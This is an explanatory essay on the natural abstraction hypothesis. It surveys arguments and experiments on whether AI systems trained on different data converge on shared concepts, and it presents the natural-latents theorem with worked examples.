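# Do Systems Trained on Different Data Form the Same Concepts?

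## What does it mean for concepts to be natural, and what would make them unique?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the physical world favours concepts such as tree, wheel and temperature, and that they owe little to the peculiarities of human minds. If so, a wide range of other learning systems, including artificial ones, should form roughly the same concepts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), set out the hypothesis in a series of online posts and announced a project to test it in 2021. Philosophers have long had a similar dispute about natural kinds, over whether some categories correspond to real divisions in nature or all of them are human conventions. Machine learning lets researchers study the question experimentally, by training two systems on different languages, or one on text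 and another on pictures, and comparing what forms inside them.

Comparing systems trained on different data settles little until we know what counts as a concept and what it would take for two systems to have the same one.

### Abstractions, latent variables and representations

An abstraction is a summary of a system that discards most of its detail and keeps what is needed for some range of predictions. For example, a gear in a gearbox contains a huge number of atoms, each with its own position and velocity, but someone predicting what the rest of the gearbox will do can ignore nearly all of that and keep one number, the angle through which the gear has turned.

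Formally, let X be the full state of the gear, Y the state of something elsewhere, and Z whatever lies between them. Noise in Z wipes out most of the detail in X before it can affect Y. An abstraction is a function f that keeps what gets through, so that f(X) predicts Y as well as X does: P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)). *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2021 post that sets out Wentworth's idea and weighs the evidence for it, stresses that f takes only X as its input. For example, an astronomer working out a planet's orbit treats the star as a point with a mass, and the same point mass works for every other distant body. But predicting when the star will explode also requires its chemical composition. So a summary is good or bad relative to a range of predictions, and the gear and the star are interesting because their summaries work for a wide range.

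*Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critical review of Wentworth's programme, gives the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The movement of each hair on the cat has no predictable effect on the mouse, because noise swamps it almost at once. The cat's position and direction do have predictable effects, and they would also matter to creatures with many other aims.

There are two ways to define precisely what it means for a particular system to have an abstraction. The first comes from statistics. An observable is a variable that appears in the system's data, and a latent variable, or latent, is one that the system's model includes to explain the observables but that never appears in the data directly. When somebody rolls a die of unknown bias many times, the rolls are observables and the bias is a latent. On this definition, a system's concepts are the latents in its model of the world.

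Two models can make the same predictions with different latents. Suppose two forecasters predict the flips of a coin whose bias is initially equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One posits a bias and updates a belief about it after each flip. The other has no notion of bias and follows a counting rule: after h heads in n flips, the chance of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Both always make the same forecasts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) connect the philosopher W. V. Quine with the general problem that models can agree on every testable prediction and still have radically different internal structures.

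The other way of making "concept" precise comes from neural networks. As a network processes a photograph or a sentence, it represents the input as lists of numbers, or vectors. Researchers can record these representations directly, unlike latents. A concept then appears as a regular pattern in the numbers. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* mentions that in some image networks, a single neuron is enough to pick out trees.

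The two readings do not fully agree. Wentworth's theory is about latents and the information they carry, but information can take forms that are useless in practice. *Natural Abstractions* illustrates this with a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. If one system stores a value and another stores only the scrambled version, they hold the same information, yet nobody could translate the second back to the first. Having the same concept must therefore require reasonably easy translation as well as the same information.

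### The hypothesis and its three parts

*Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the post that announced Wentworth's project, divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. The second is that many different learning systems converge on approximately the same summaries. The third is that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language.

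The claim that the world abstracts well is the least controversial. Billions of variables could in principle affect how fast a sled slides down a slope, yet an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen of them gets a consistent speed. Wentworth argues in a set of lecture slides that something like this must hold fairly often, or science would not work the way it does. Household objects can also be described with few variables. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a water bottle, and a few more describe the lid.

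The argument depends mostly on convergence, which is a claim about what goes on inside a system. A reader of the announcement asked whether it could be tested by checking that different systems make the same predictions. Wentworth said no, because systems can behave identically while using very different internal structures. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he gave the extreme case of a system that encrypts everything on the way in and decrypts it on the way out, with what looks like pure noise in the middle, and still behaves optimally. So good performance cannot by itself push systems towards shared concepts. Wentworth expects robustness to do this, because training and evolution both tend to favour structures that keep working when the data or the system's own settings change a little.

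This is still a conjecture. Wentworth has not settled which systems it covers, though he suggests that limited computing power and some selection process are relevant. *Natural Abstractions* noted in 2023 that no theorem yet implied convergence in any form. The programme's main effort in 2023 and 2024 went into natural latents, a class of latents that guarantee translation between models, according to its progress report, *The Plan*. This guarantee applies to systems that have such latents, but it does not yet give a reason to expect that systems will learn them.

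The best-known argument for the claim about human concepts starts from infants. A child can learn the word "apple" after hearing it once or twice while looking at one. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images, and a concept of apple has to classify each one as an apple or not. A learner with no prior preference among the possible classifications would need about that many labelled examples. Children must therefore start with a short list of candidate meanings, and Wentworth told AXRP that natural abstractions would be the obvious explanation of the list. The argument is strong evidence that the list exists but weaker evidence about its origin, because children and their parents have the same kind of brain, and a list built into that brain would work just as well. *Natural Abstractions* accordingly treats similarity among human minds as only weak evidence about minds in general.

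The claims can come apart. Networks might converge with one another on summaries that no human uses, in a world that abstracts perfectly well.

### The English and Chinese puzzle

*The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* raises the awkward possibility that an AI trained on English text and another trained on Chinese text might form different abstractions about the world. If they did, which set would be the natural one?

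The post approaches this question through cross-cultural psychology. In *The Geography of Thought*, Richard Nisbett argued that the Western distinction between "human" and "animal" made evolution harder to accept in the West than in East Asia, where people had never put humans at the top of a chain of being. Humans of different cultures are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. If even their concepts don't match, strong convergence across minds in general looks doubtful.

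The case is hypothetical. English has one word, "rice", where Mandarin has separate words for the plant, the raw grain and the cooked food. But English speakers can easily tell these three apart, and a model trained on English may well do the same. The hypothesis is about concepts, not words, so the puzzle arises only if the two models also differ in their latents or their representations. Only experiments can show whether they do.

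In a comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Maxwell distinguished two hypotheses. Under the unique abstraction hypothesis, there is one definitive set of abstractions, and capable systems converge on it. Under the useful abstraction hypothesis, there is a limited stock of good abstractions, and different systems use different parts of it. If systems do form different concepts, that would be evidence against the first hypothesis but compatible with the second. Maxwell accepted only the useful version. He pointed out that languages, cultures and even academic fields produce different abstractions, although the people in them have practically identical brains. In science, uniqueness would imply a single natural theory for each phenomenon, and the existence of competing schools seems to be evidence against that.

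The puzzle threatens uniqueness, because if there is one definitive set of natural concepts, two systems that have both learned well cannot end up with different sets. A defender can reply that at least one of the systems has picked up unnatural concepts by historical accident. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* suggests this about the line between human and animal, which people drew long before anyone had a concept of evolution. That may be right in this case, but without an independent test of naturalness, a defender could explain away any disagreement this way, and the hypothesis would stop predicting anything. Maxwell also saw a practical difficulty, because the people operating an AI would have to make sure that their own concepts were the natural ones. Some ancient cultures had no number zero, and people today may lack a comparable concept without knowing it.

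The useful version can accommodate the puzzle, perhaps too easily. It allows the English model to have one part of the stock and the Chinese model another, and nobody has said how large the stock is. If it is large enough, any two sets of concepts would count as selections from it. The claim has some content because Maxwell also expects the number of useful abstractions to be manageable, so that an AI that learns a wide range of them will probably learn the human ones too.

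One reader of the 2021 post thought that the two versions could be reconciled. Any given system may have a single complete summary, containing everything that noise does not erase, while each learner picks up only the parts it can sense or needs. Only the complete summary would then be unique. The proposal is attractive, but it gives up much of what made uniqueness worth wanting, because two learners could draw on the same summary and have few concepts in common. A weaker possibility than either of Maxwell's is that two learners merely resemble each other on data both have seen, with no shared set of concepts behind the resemblance. A high similarity score between two models is compatible with this possibility and with both of Maxwell's.

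### Snow, and the concepts a system would form

Wentworth began his comment on the post by conceding that what counts as a natural abstraction depends on the data. People who have never encountered snow probably have no concept of it, and snow is not a natural abstraction of their data. But if the same people are put somewhere snowy, he wrote, they will immediately recognise snow as "a thing".

The example distinguishes the concepts a system has from those it would form with more data. *Natural Abstractions* makes a separate claim about each. The first is that most systems learn subsets of the same abstractions. The second is that general-purpose systems can in principle learn the rest, often from very few examples, once those abstractions become relevant to them. Neither claim guarantees the other. For example, two systems might learn subsets of the same abstractions even though one of them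 could not learn those that only the other has.

*Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) formally defines the operations that minds perform on concepts. It distinguishes generalisation, which extends an existing concept to new instances, from learning, which acquires a new concept. An islander who decides that snow is a kind of cold white sand has only generalised the concept of sand. Wentworth's claim requires the islander to learn a new concept quickly.

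This suggests a further test for the two language models, besides comparing them after training. One could give the English model a little Chinese text and count how many examples it needs to form a concept it lacked. If a handful were enough, that would favour Wentworth's view. If it needed as many as it would for an arbitrary category invented by an experimenter, the concept would look more like a local convention. This count is more informative than comparing the trained models, since two models trained on everything may well turn out alike for that reason alone.

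Snow is a favourable example for Wentworth, though, because the islanders lack the concept only for want of experience. English and Chinese speakers both live among people, animals and trees, so if their concepts of these differ, lack of experience isn't the reason. The snow example explains why a group might lack a concept, but not how two groups might sort the same things into different concepts. For that case, Wentworth relies on the further claim that the available concepts are discrete, with no continuum of slightly different tree concepts.

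Wentworth also disagrees with the 2021 post *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* about how much a learner's starting point matters. According to the post, AI systems should be expected to form human-like abstractions only when their priors, meaning what they assume or know beforehand, resemble human ones. Wentworth replied that for an extremely wide range of priors, the data should completely outweigh the difference. If he is right, the differences between a neural network and a brain matter less than the differences in what they have learned from, so differences in training data are the harder test for his hypothesis. He makes an exception for very large machines, which might use abstractions that cannot fit in a human brain.

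All this affects whether people can read an AI's concepts. If humans and networks share one set, researchers can look inside a network for familiar concepts and expect to find them in a fairly simple form. If they share only a stock, researchers must first check whether a given concept in the network corresponds to a human one, which was the part of Wentworth's project that Maxwell found most promising. Shared concepts also matter for giving an AI goals. People care about trees, windows and other people, not about fluctuations in quantum fields, so they need to state the goals in those terms, and the AI needs to have the corresponding concepts. In his comment on the post, Wentworth gave at least an 85 per cent chance that the hypothesis holds and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He was less sure about human values themselves, because they can differ so much between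 cultures. Being able to learn a concept later is not enough, because an instruction to protect a forest is of little use unless the system has something close to the human concept of a forest by the time it acts.

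## Do abstractions depend on the observer's senses, limits and goals?

Wentworth's islanders had no concept of snow because they had never seen any. Alfred Harwood thinks two learners can form different concepts even when they have seen the same things. In a 2024 post, *Abstractions are not Natural*, he argues that when systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar and hardly at all because of the world. He starts by asking when a supporter of the natural abstraction hypothesis would accept a difference between two systems' abstractions as evidence against it.

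### Four conditions for convergence

Two systems might watch the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through an otherwise identical black-and-white camera. Only the first would form a concept of blue. A supporter of the hypothesis would attribute this difference to the cameras, and Harwood finds that reasonable. But then the hypothesis must assume that the systems have similar senses, or at least senses that let in roughly the same information.

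The hypothesis must also be limited to observers in similar environments. The people of North Sentinel Island, who have almost no contact with outsiders, presumably have no concept of a laptop. This would count against the hypothesis only if one of them moved to a city, used a laptop every day and still had no concept of one.

The systems also need similar constraints to form the same concepts. A tarantula exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history would not form a concept of Bulgaria, because its brain is not capable of it. A system with unlimited memory and computing power could keep track of every detail and might have no use for abstractions.

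Harwood defends the condition of similar goals at most length. Honeybees recognise the dance another bee uses to signal nectar 40 metres away, but humans don't, because they have no need to. A supporter might answer that humans can learn what the dance means, which suggests that very different minds can share a concept. Harwood replies that this took people years of study, and that they managed it only because they wanted to understand bees. He thinks it is misleading to say that systems converge naturally if they do so only when one sets out to learn the other's concepts.

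Bees differ from people in their senses and brains as well as their goals, so Harwood also describes a game in which only the goals differ.

### The pixel game

The board has 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white. An agent sees the whole board and can move a cursor one pixel at a time and flip the colour of the pixel underneath. After a million steps, it gets one point for every black pixel in the top half and one for every white pixel in the bottom half. The board then resets to a random pattern.

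One perfect program deals with each pixel separately, using no abstraction. When the cursor is on the first pixel, for example, the program flips the pixel if it is white and moves on if it is black. With two rules per pixel, it needs 72 rules in all. A shorter program uses an abstraction: it treats all the pixels in a half alike, so it needs only four rules plus a definition of the two halves. Harwood infers that training which penalises long programs would produce the abstraction, while training without the penalty might not.

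Harwood then keeps the penalty and changes the goal. System A plays as before. System B gets a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square. He expects A to form the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and B to form "outer rim" and "middle square".

Each half of the board contains exactly 10 of the 20 rim pixels and 8 of the 16 inner ones. Knowing which half a pixel is in therefore doesn't help B choose its colour, and knowing whether it is on the rim doesn't help A. A board that A has finished perfectly earns B 18 points out of 36, which is what B would expect from a random pattern.

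One reader of the post objected that these categories all come from the scoring rules rather than the board, and suggested letting both systems play on the same board. A would then have to predict which pixels B would flip back, so a capable A would learn about the rim even though its own goal doesn't involve it. This is a good answer to the claim that only similar goals produce similar abstractions, although it works by making B part of A's environment.

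The game also favours Harwood in a way the physical world may not. Its pixels start out random and don't affect one another, so the environment contains nothing to summarise. In the gear example, by contrast, noise destroys nearly all the detail before it reaches any observer, whatever the observer wants to know. The game shows that goals can determine a system's abstractions when the environment doesn't supply any, but it leaves open what happens when the environment does.

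An experiment with real networks comes closer to that case. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks to reach a goal in a maze. Both networks received the same images and learned to solve the maze, and their designs differed only in their output layers. One used the DQN algorithm, which estimates how much reward each move will eventually bring. The other used PPO, which directly adjusts how likely the network is to choose each move.

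The maze has symmetries, so some positions are equivalent, meaning that swapping them and relabelling the moves to match leaves the task unchanged. The DQN network represented equivalent positions similarly, but not positions that merely shared a best move. The PPO network did the reverse. Overlap between the two groupings is too small to explain these results, since only 5 per cent of the pairs that share a best move are also equivalent. A third network, which gathered its experience in the same way as PPO but learned to estimate rewards, grouped positions as DQN did. This suggests that the learning objective caused the difference.

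These networks had the same goal, but training rewarded them for getting different things right, which Harwood would count as a difference in constraints. The result supports his view for systems that learn a single task. It is harder to dismiss than the pixel game result because the maze has its own structure, which both networks could have used.

### Is the hypothesis trivial once the conditions are added?

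With all four conditions, the hypothesis is that systems will converge if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. Harwood thinks this comes dangerously close to what he calls the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, which is that systems will converge if they "are exactly the same in every respect".

Harwood considers several ways of avoiding this. One is to say that only some abstractions are natural, and that blue and "top half" aren't among them. He responds by challenging readers to name any abstraction, and says he will design a system that lacks it by changing the senses, the goal or one of the other conditions. Readers proposed the counting numbers, "full" and "empty", and "food". It is harder to design a system without these than one without blue, but a system with a sufficiently narrow task could presumably do without any of them. The challenge is therefore easy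 for Harwood to win, but winning it is weak evidence against a hypothesis about what most systems will do.

Alex Altair, a researcher who discussed the question with Harwood, suggested measuring similarity instead. He thought that small changes in a system's goals might produce only small changes in its abstractions, and that a large change in abstractions might require a wildly different and contrived goal. Harwood found this promising, but his own game seems to be evidence against it, because the scoring rules for A and B are about equally simple but produce categories with nothing in common.

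A supporter could also fall back on the weaker claim that the world has an objective set of good abstractions, whether or not most systems find them. General relativity, for example, may be the right way to think about gravity even though many intelligent agents never learn it. The supporter would then need a separate argument for convergence, such as a proof that no agent can achieve its goals without those abstractions.

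*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, accepts the conditions but denies that they make the claim empty. It uses convergent evolution as its model. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because both need to move fast through water. Squid and octopuses live in the same water but look nothing like sharks or dolphins, partly because they have no backbone. This kind of convergence is real and informative, but it depends on features that the animals happen to share.

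The post gives an example from image classifiers. A standard classifier labels apples as people do, but adding a faint pattern of noise that people barely notice can make it label an apple a toaster with high confidence. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers on copies of an image at several resolutions. The image changes that led these classifiers to a wrong label tended to make sense to people too. For instance, the change that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow. So a detail of a network's design can affect whether its concept of a mountain matches the human one, even if the training pictures are much the same.

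This answers the charge of triviality, because sharks and dolphins are far from identical. But it gives up the claim that mattered most for AI, that a system quite unlike a human would still have recognisably human concepts. One reader of the post thought this claim could still hold if it required only pressures that nearly every learner faces, namely to predict well and to use little time and memory. Requiring more, the reader wrote, would weaken the claim in the way that matters.

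### Pressure, volume and temperature

Harwood's examples mostly involve animals and games, but the same dispute arises over gases, the standard example of a system that abstracts well. Martín Soto's dialogue with Wentworth, *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024), begins by suggesting that pressure is a useful abstraction only because people care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared about the exact position of one particle would have no use for it.

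Wentworth disagreed, arguing that pressure, volume and temperature summarise nearly everything the earlier state of a gas reveals about its later state, which includes the particle's position. Soto replied that sorting the possible arrangements of the gas by pressure is independent of sorting them by the particle's position, so tracking pressure doesn't help to find the particle. Wentworth answered that observers' measurements determine which arrangements they can tell apart, and that their only choice is whether to discard some of that information. The motion of a gas is chaotic, so without extremely precise measurements nobody can predict where the particle will be any better than pressure, volume and temperature allow.

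Soto used this answer to support his own position. If observations determine what an observer can distinguish, then an observer with different senses could distinguish different things, and different variables might best summarize them. Pressure, volume and temperature would be natural only relative to a set of senses. Wentworth agreed that this sounded right.

At the end of 2025, however, he wrote in *The Plan* that it makes no difference whether the observer is a human, a superintelligence or an alien. Every collision between molecules in a gas multiplies any uncertainty the observer has, until the only useful information left is the energy, the number of particles and the volume. He called this loss of information a property of the gas.

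The two statements can be reconciled. If each collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty by ten, measuring a million times more precisely extends its predictions by only six collisions. A molecule in ordinary air collides billions of times a second, so sharper senses gain almost nothing. Different senses can still matter. If the box holds two isotopes, the number of atoms of each is conserved despite the chaos, so an observer that can tell the isotopes apart has a variable that others lack. The gas determines which quantities last, but an observer can use only those its senses let it detect. The stock of good abstractions is therefore limited, but not every observer gets the same set.

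### Wentworth's replies to the four conditions

Replying to Harwood in the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth conceded outright that the hypothesis requires systems to interact with mostly the same environment. If they don't, their differences provide little evidence about the hypothesis.

This concession matters for the English and Chinese language models. If text is a model's environment, the two models have different environments, and differences between their concepts don't count against the hypothesis. If text is more like a sense through which each model observes a world that both languages describe, the models share an environment, and such differences do count against it. The second reading seems fairer for apples and rivers, which exist whatever language people speak. It is less clear for customs and institutions, because the two bodies of text may describe different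 ones.

Wentworth denied that systems need similar senses to form the same concepts, though he expected that the more their senses differ, the more capable they must be before they converge. Humans can't see infrared, ultraviolet or radio waves, but all of these became useful concepts as human abilities grew. Another reader mentioned Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and learned to speak using her other senses.

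Neither example quite settles the point. Keller learned from people who already had the concepts, so her case shows that a concept can reach someone by an unusual route, but not that she would have formed it alone. People discovered infrared by building instruments, which in effect gave them new senses. An agent that can run experiments might do the same, but a network that only receives a fixed collection of black-and-white pictures can't, however capable it is otherwise, so the reply is weaker for such systems.

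Wentworth also denied that constraints, training pressures and goals need to match for systems to converge. He called a failure to converge when these differ "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis, provided that the pressures and goals, together with the environment, reward fairly general-purpose capabilities and the system acquires them.

In the conversation with Soto, he explains why he thinks goals matter less for general systems. In a game that reveals how to win only near the end, a good player spends the early stages gathering resources, information and tools that will help under almost any rule, and so learns concepts that would serve many different goals. Agents in the real world are often in much the same position, since they don't know in advance what they will need.

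The argument is weaker for the things an agent ultimately wants. One reader of the dialogue doubted that anyone except a religious Jew would naturally develop the concept of a kosher animal. Others can learn it once they meet observant Jews and need to predict what they will do.

### Does "generally capable" do the work that "similar" did?

Wentworth writes that full generality requires being able to use nearly all the natural abstractions. This proviso could make the claim trivial again. If that were the definition of generality, general systems would share abstractions by definition, and a supporter could dismiss any system with different abstractions as not general enough. The falsification condition therefore needs a measure of capability that doesn't refer to abstractions.

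Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, provide one. They consider an agent that receives goals made up of several steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. They prove that an observer who sees only how the agent behaves can calculate an estimate P̂ such that

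|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Because the agent is competent, each choice shows which goal is more likely to succeed, and together the choices narrow down an event's probability. For an event with probability one half, the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth if the agent does at least half as well as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps. It is within 0.01 if the agent is equally competent at goals of up to 10,001 steps.

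Under this definition, two agents could have different designs and training and still both be "generally capable", in which case both would contain accurate models of their environment. They must be similar in that each is competent at a wide range of goals, including those that matter to the other, but this is a much looser similarity than wanting the same things.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, although the models recovered from partly random agents are less accurate. It also shows that less general agents contain enough information to recover a model of their environment.

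The theorem guarantees only information about probabilities, which an agent could store in an enormous table with no abstractions. The original version also takes the list of possible states as given, so it can't show how different agents would divide up the world.

Wentworth connects information to abstractions through the amount of computation that reasoning takes. A system can reason without abstractions, for instance by simulating everything at the quantum level, which is correct but takes an enormous amount of computation. If it uses an abstraction that doesn't fit the world, its predictions will be wrong. He argues that reasoning that is "both cheap and correct" has to use natural abstractions.

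In the pixel game, though, A's and B's programs are both short and correct, but they use different categories. Making the player more general doesn't help. There are 2^36 possible target patterns, about 69 billion, and a player that might have to produce any of them gains nothing by grouping pixels before it knows the target, so it has to keep track of all 36. The argument therefore needs a world in which a few summaries that take few resources to use serve many goals, as in a gas but not on the pixel board. If some part of the world offered several sets of summaries that took equally few resources, saving resources would be no reason to prefer one of them.

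Which calculations are easy also depends on the system doing them. A reader of *The Plan* pointed out that nobody can explain intuitively why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because the answer depends on too many interactions for a human mind to follow, but a computer can find it by simulating the molecules. A system that ran such simulations as easily as people do arithmetic would have less need for human chemical concepts.

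Wentworth predicts that a narrow system will typically use only a subset of the natural abstractions, and that systems with similar senses or goals will tend to use more similar subsets. The networks in the maze fit this prediction if both ways of grouping positions are natural abstractions. Halvagal and colleagues also found both groupings in a language model, depending on how the prompt described a navigation task. This is roughly what Wentworth would expect of a more general system, which should have both groupings available and use whichever suits the situation. On a selection of Atari games, the algorithms whose groupings followed the structure of the environment also transferred better to new tasks.

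Almost any result from a narrow system would fit this prediction, as with Maxwell's stock of useful abstractions, and a system that has had little data may just be wrong about the world. Wentworth's claim that the available concepts are discrete is easier to test, by training many narrow systems on goals that differ by small steps. If Wentworth is right, their concepts should stay the same over a range of goals and then change abruptly. On the pixel board they would probably change gradually, because a scoring rule can move the boundary between two regions one pixel at a time.

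## When does agreement in prediction guarantee shared concepts?

Two agents that are generally capable in Richens and colleagues' sense might agree on every prediction and still share no concepts. Wentworth and Lorell assume this agreement and ask what else must hold for one agent's latents to be translatable into the other's.

The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observables, X1 and X2. These could be photographs of opposite sides of an object, or the states of a gas in two distant parts of a box. Both models give the same probability to every combination of values, but Alice and Bob may explain the observables with quite different latents. The theorem gives the conditions under which Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

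### Mediation, redundancy and the theorem

A latent L mediates between X1 and X2 if the observables are independent for anyone who knows L:

P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) P(X2 | L).

Someone who knows the bias of a die learns nothing about one roll from another, so the bias mediates between the rolls. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' latents to be mediators, because otherwise the latents wouldn't fully explain the connection between the observables.

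A variable R is redundant if each observable determines it by itself, so that R = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. For example, the colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a picture of its frame, since any one patch reveals it.

A natural latent is a latent that satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close. Any sizeable part of the gas reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant parts are practically independent.

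The central result is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose L is a mediator, R is redundant, and we know the value of L. Then X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. But both equal R, so R is independent of itself. If R takes some value with probability p, independence requires p = p × p, so p is either 0 or 1. So once we know L, R has only one possible value. Intuitively, L accounts for all the information the two observables share, and R consists entirely of such information.

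Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so any mediator Bob chooses determines it. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, and the two carry exactly the same information.

No other kind of mediator gives Alice this guarantee. X1 is itself a mediator between X1 and X2, because once X1 is known, X2 adds no information about it. X2 is a mediator for the same reason, so Bob could use either observable as his latent. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be a function of both X1 alone and X2 alone, which makes it redundant.

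The guarantee only runs one way, since Bob's latent may contain a great deal that Alice's doesn't. It also ensures only that Bob's latent contains the information needed to calculate Alice's. The calculation itself may be too hard for anyone to carry out, as with inverting a one-way permutation.

Apart from the theorem, Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect agents to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that must predict with limited memory will tend to keep it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that can't safely rely on any single input will tend to track it.

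### Shared bits and coin flips

In the simplest example, X1 and X2 share one fair bit S, and each also has a private fair bit, so X1 = (S, U) and X2 = (S, V). S is a natural latent because either observable reveals it and, once it is known, only the independent private bits remain. If Alice uses S as her latent, she can be sure that Bob's latent contains it. If Alice instead uses all of X1 and Bob uses all of X2, both latents are mediators and the two agents still make identical predictions, but Bob's latent contains no information about U.

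Now let X1 be a single fair bit and X2 a copy of it that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Taking X1 as the latent satisfies mediation perfectly, but X2 reveals X1 only imperfectly. We can measure the shortfall by the conditional entropy H(X1 | X2), the average number of bits that someone who knows X2 still needs in order to learn X1. Here it is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

nearly half of the one bit that the latent contains. A constant would be perfectly redundant, but it would leave the 0.53 bits that the observables share unexplained. No exact natural latent exists, because no function of X1 except a constant always equals a function of X2. If Alice used X1 and Bob used X2, their concepts would agree nine times out of ten, which might easily pass for having the same concept.

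Larger observables can remove the difficulty. Suppose X1 and X2 each consist of a hundred noisy copies of one hidden bit, with the same error rate. A majority vote within either set almost always recovers it, so the hidden bit is very nearly a natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for a more realistic case. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is heads if most of the flips were heads. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches, and the median is approximately redundant because it is usually the same in both. Someone who has seen only the second batch lacks an average of 0.058 bits of information about the median of the first.

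A rough calculation supports this figure. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is substantially uncertain only when the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. This happens 6 per cent of the time, and the uncertainty is then roughly one bit. In general, by the theorem, the error is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

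The median isn't a natural latent, since a batch of coin flips with 900 heads and one with 600 have the same median but lead to very different predictions about the next batch. Wentworth and Lorell treat the coin's bias as an approximate natural latent between large batches. The bias has to be rounded, because a single batch isn't enough to determine it to many decimal places, but rounding it too coarsely leaves the batches correlated.

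Calculations like this partly answer a criticism that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made in 2023. Soares shared Wentworth's hope of finding concepts that even a superintelligence would use, but thought the mathematics was oversold. Wentworth's main theorem at the time concerned an infinite collection of variables. Soares constructed an example in which the amount of information shared by infinitely many variables differs from the limit of the amounts shared by larger and larger finite collections. The theorem therefore didn't establish anything about large finite collections, such as all the windows in the world.

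In reply, Wentworth conceded that he had "definitely underestimated the difficulty" of extending the results to finite approximations. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems on natural latents need only two variables and have explicit error bounds. This answers Soares's technical objection, but it is much less clear that ordinary concepts such as "window" satisfy the theorems' conditions closely enough for the bounds to be useful.

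### Colour and shape

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree about the observables. An invented example illustrates what can happen when their data differ.

Alice has seen only red balls and blue cubes, in equal numbers. Bob has seen red balls, red cubes, blue balls and blue cubes, also in equal numbers. Both have one photograph of each object from the front and one from the back. Every photograph shows the object's colour and shape, and its lighting is unrelated to anything in the other photograph.

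In Alice's data, the natural latent is a single bit that distinguishes red balls from blue cubes. Either photograph reveals it, and it explains everything the photographs have in common. Alice has no reason to distinguish colour from shape, because in her data they are the same variable. In Bob's data, the natural latent is two bits, one for colour and one for shape. If Bob tracked only colour, his two photographs would still share a bit of information about shape.

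Alice has therefore merged two concepts that Bob keeps apart, although neither has made a mistake. Each latent satisfies mediation and redundancy in its owner's data. The guarantee of shared concepts does not apply because it requires Alice and Bob to agree on the observables, and Bob gives a red cube a probability of one quarter while Alice gives it zero.

If we show Alice and Bob only red balls and blue cubes, the premise holds again and the theorem applies. Bob's two bits always vary together on these objects, so they carry the same information as Alice's one. If we compared them only on objects both have seen, Alice and Bob would agree perfectly. We would see the difference only if we showed them a red cube, which Alice cannot classify with her concept.

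Like Wentworth's islanders with snow, Alice might need only a few red cubes to separate colour from shape. But this would depend on how she learns, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The English and Chinese language models are a harder case than Alice and Bob because they don't have the same observables, since one predicts English text and the other Chinese. To apply the theorem, we would have to let X1 and X2 be parts of the world that both bodies of text describe, and show that both models make the same predictions about them.

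### How closely must predictions agree?

No two trained systems agree exactly, so it matters whether approximate agreement is enough. In the example of colour and shape, it often would be. If Bob sees an exception to Alice's rule only once in a thousand objects, someone who knows an object's colour needs only 0.011 more bits, on average, to learn its shape. Bob's pair of concepts is then nearly equivalent to Alice's single one. But Alice and Bob still disagree completely about what to do with a red cube.

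The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but according to Wentworth's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), it does not tolerate small differences between the agents' predictions.

Neural networks show a similar contrast between exact and approximate agreement. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) studies networks that turn an input x into a vector f(x) and each possible output y into a vector g(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), and the dot product is larger the more closely the two vectors line up. Many image classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, where x is the text so far and y is the next word or word fragment.

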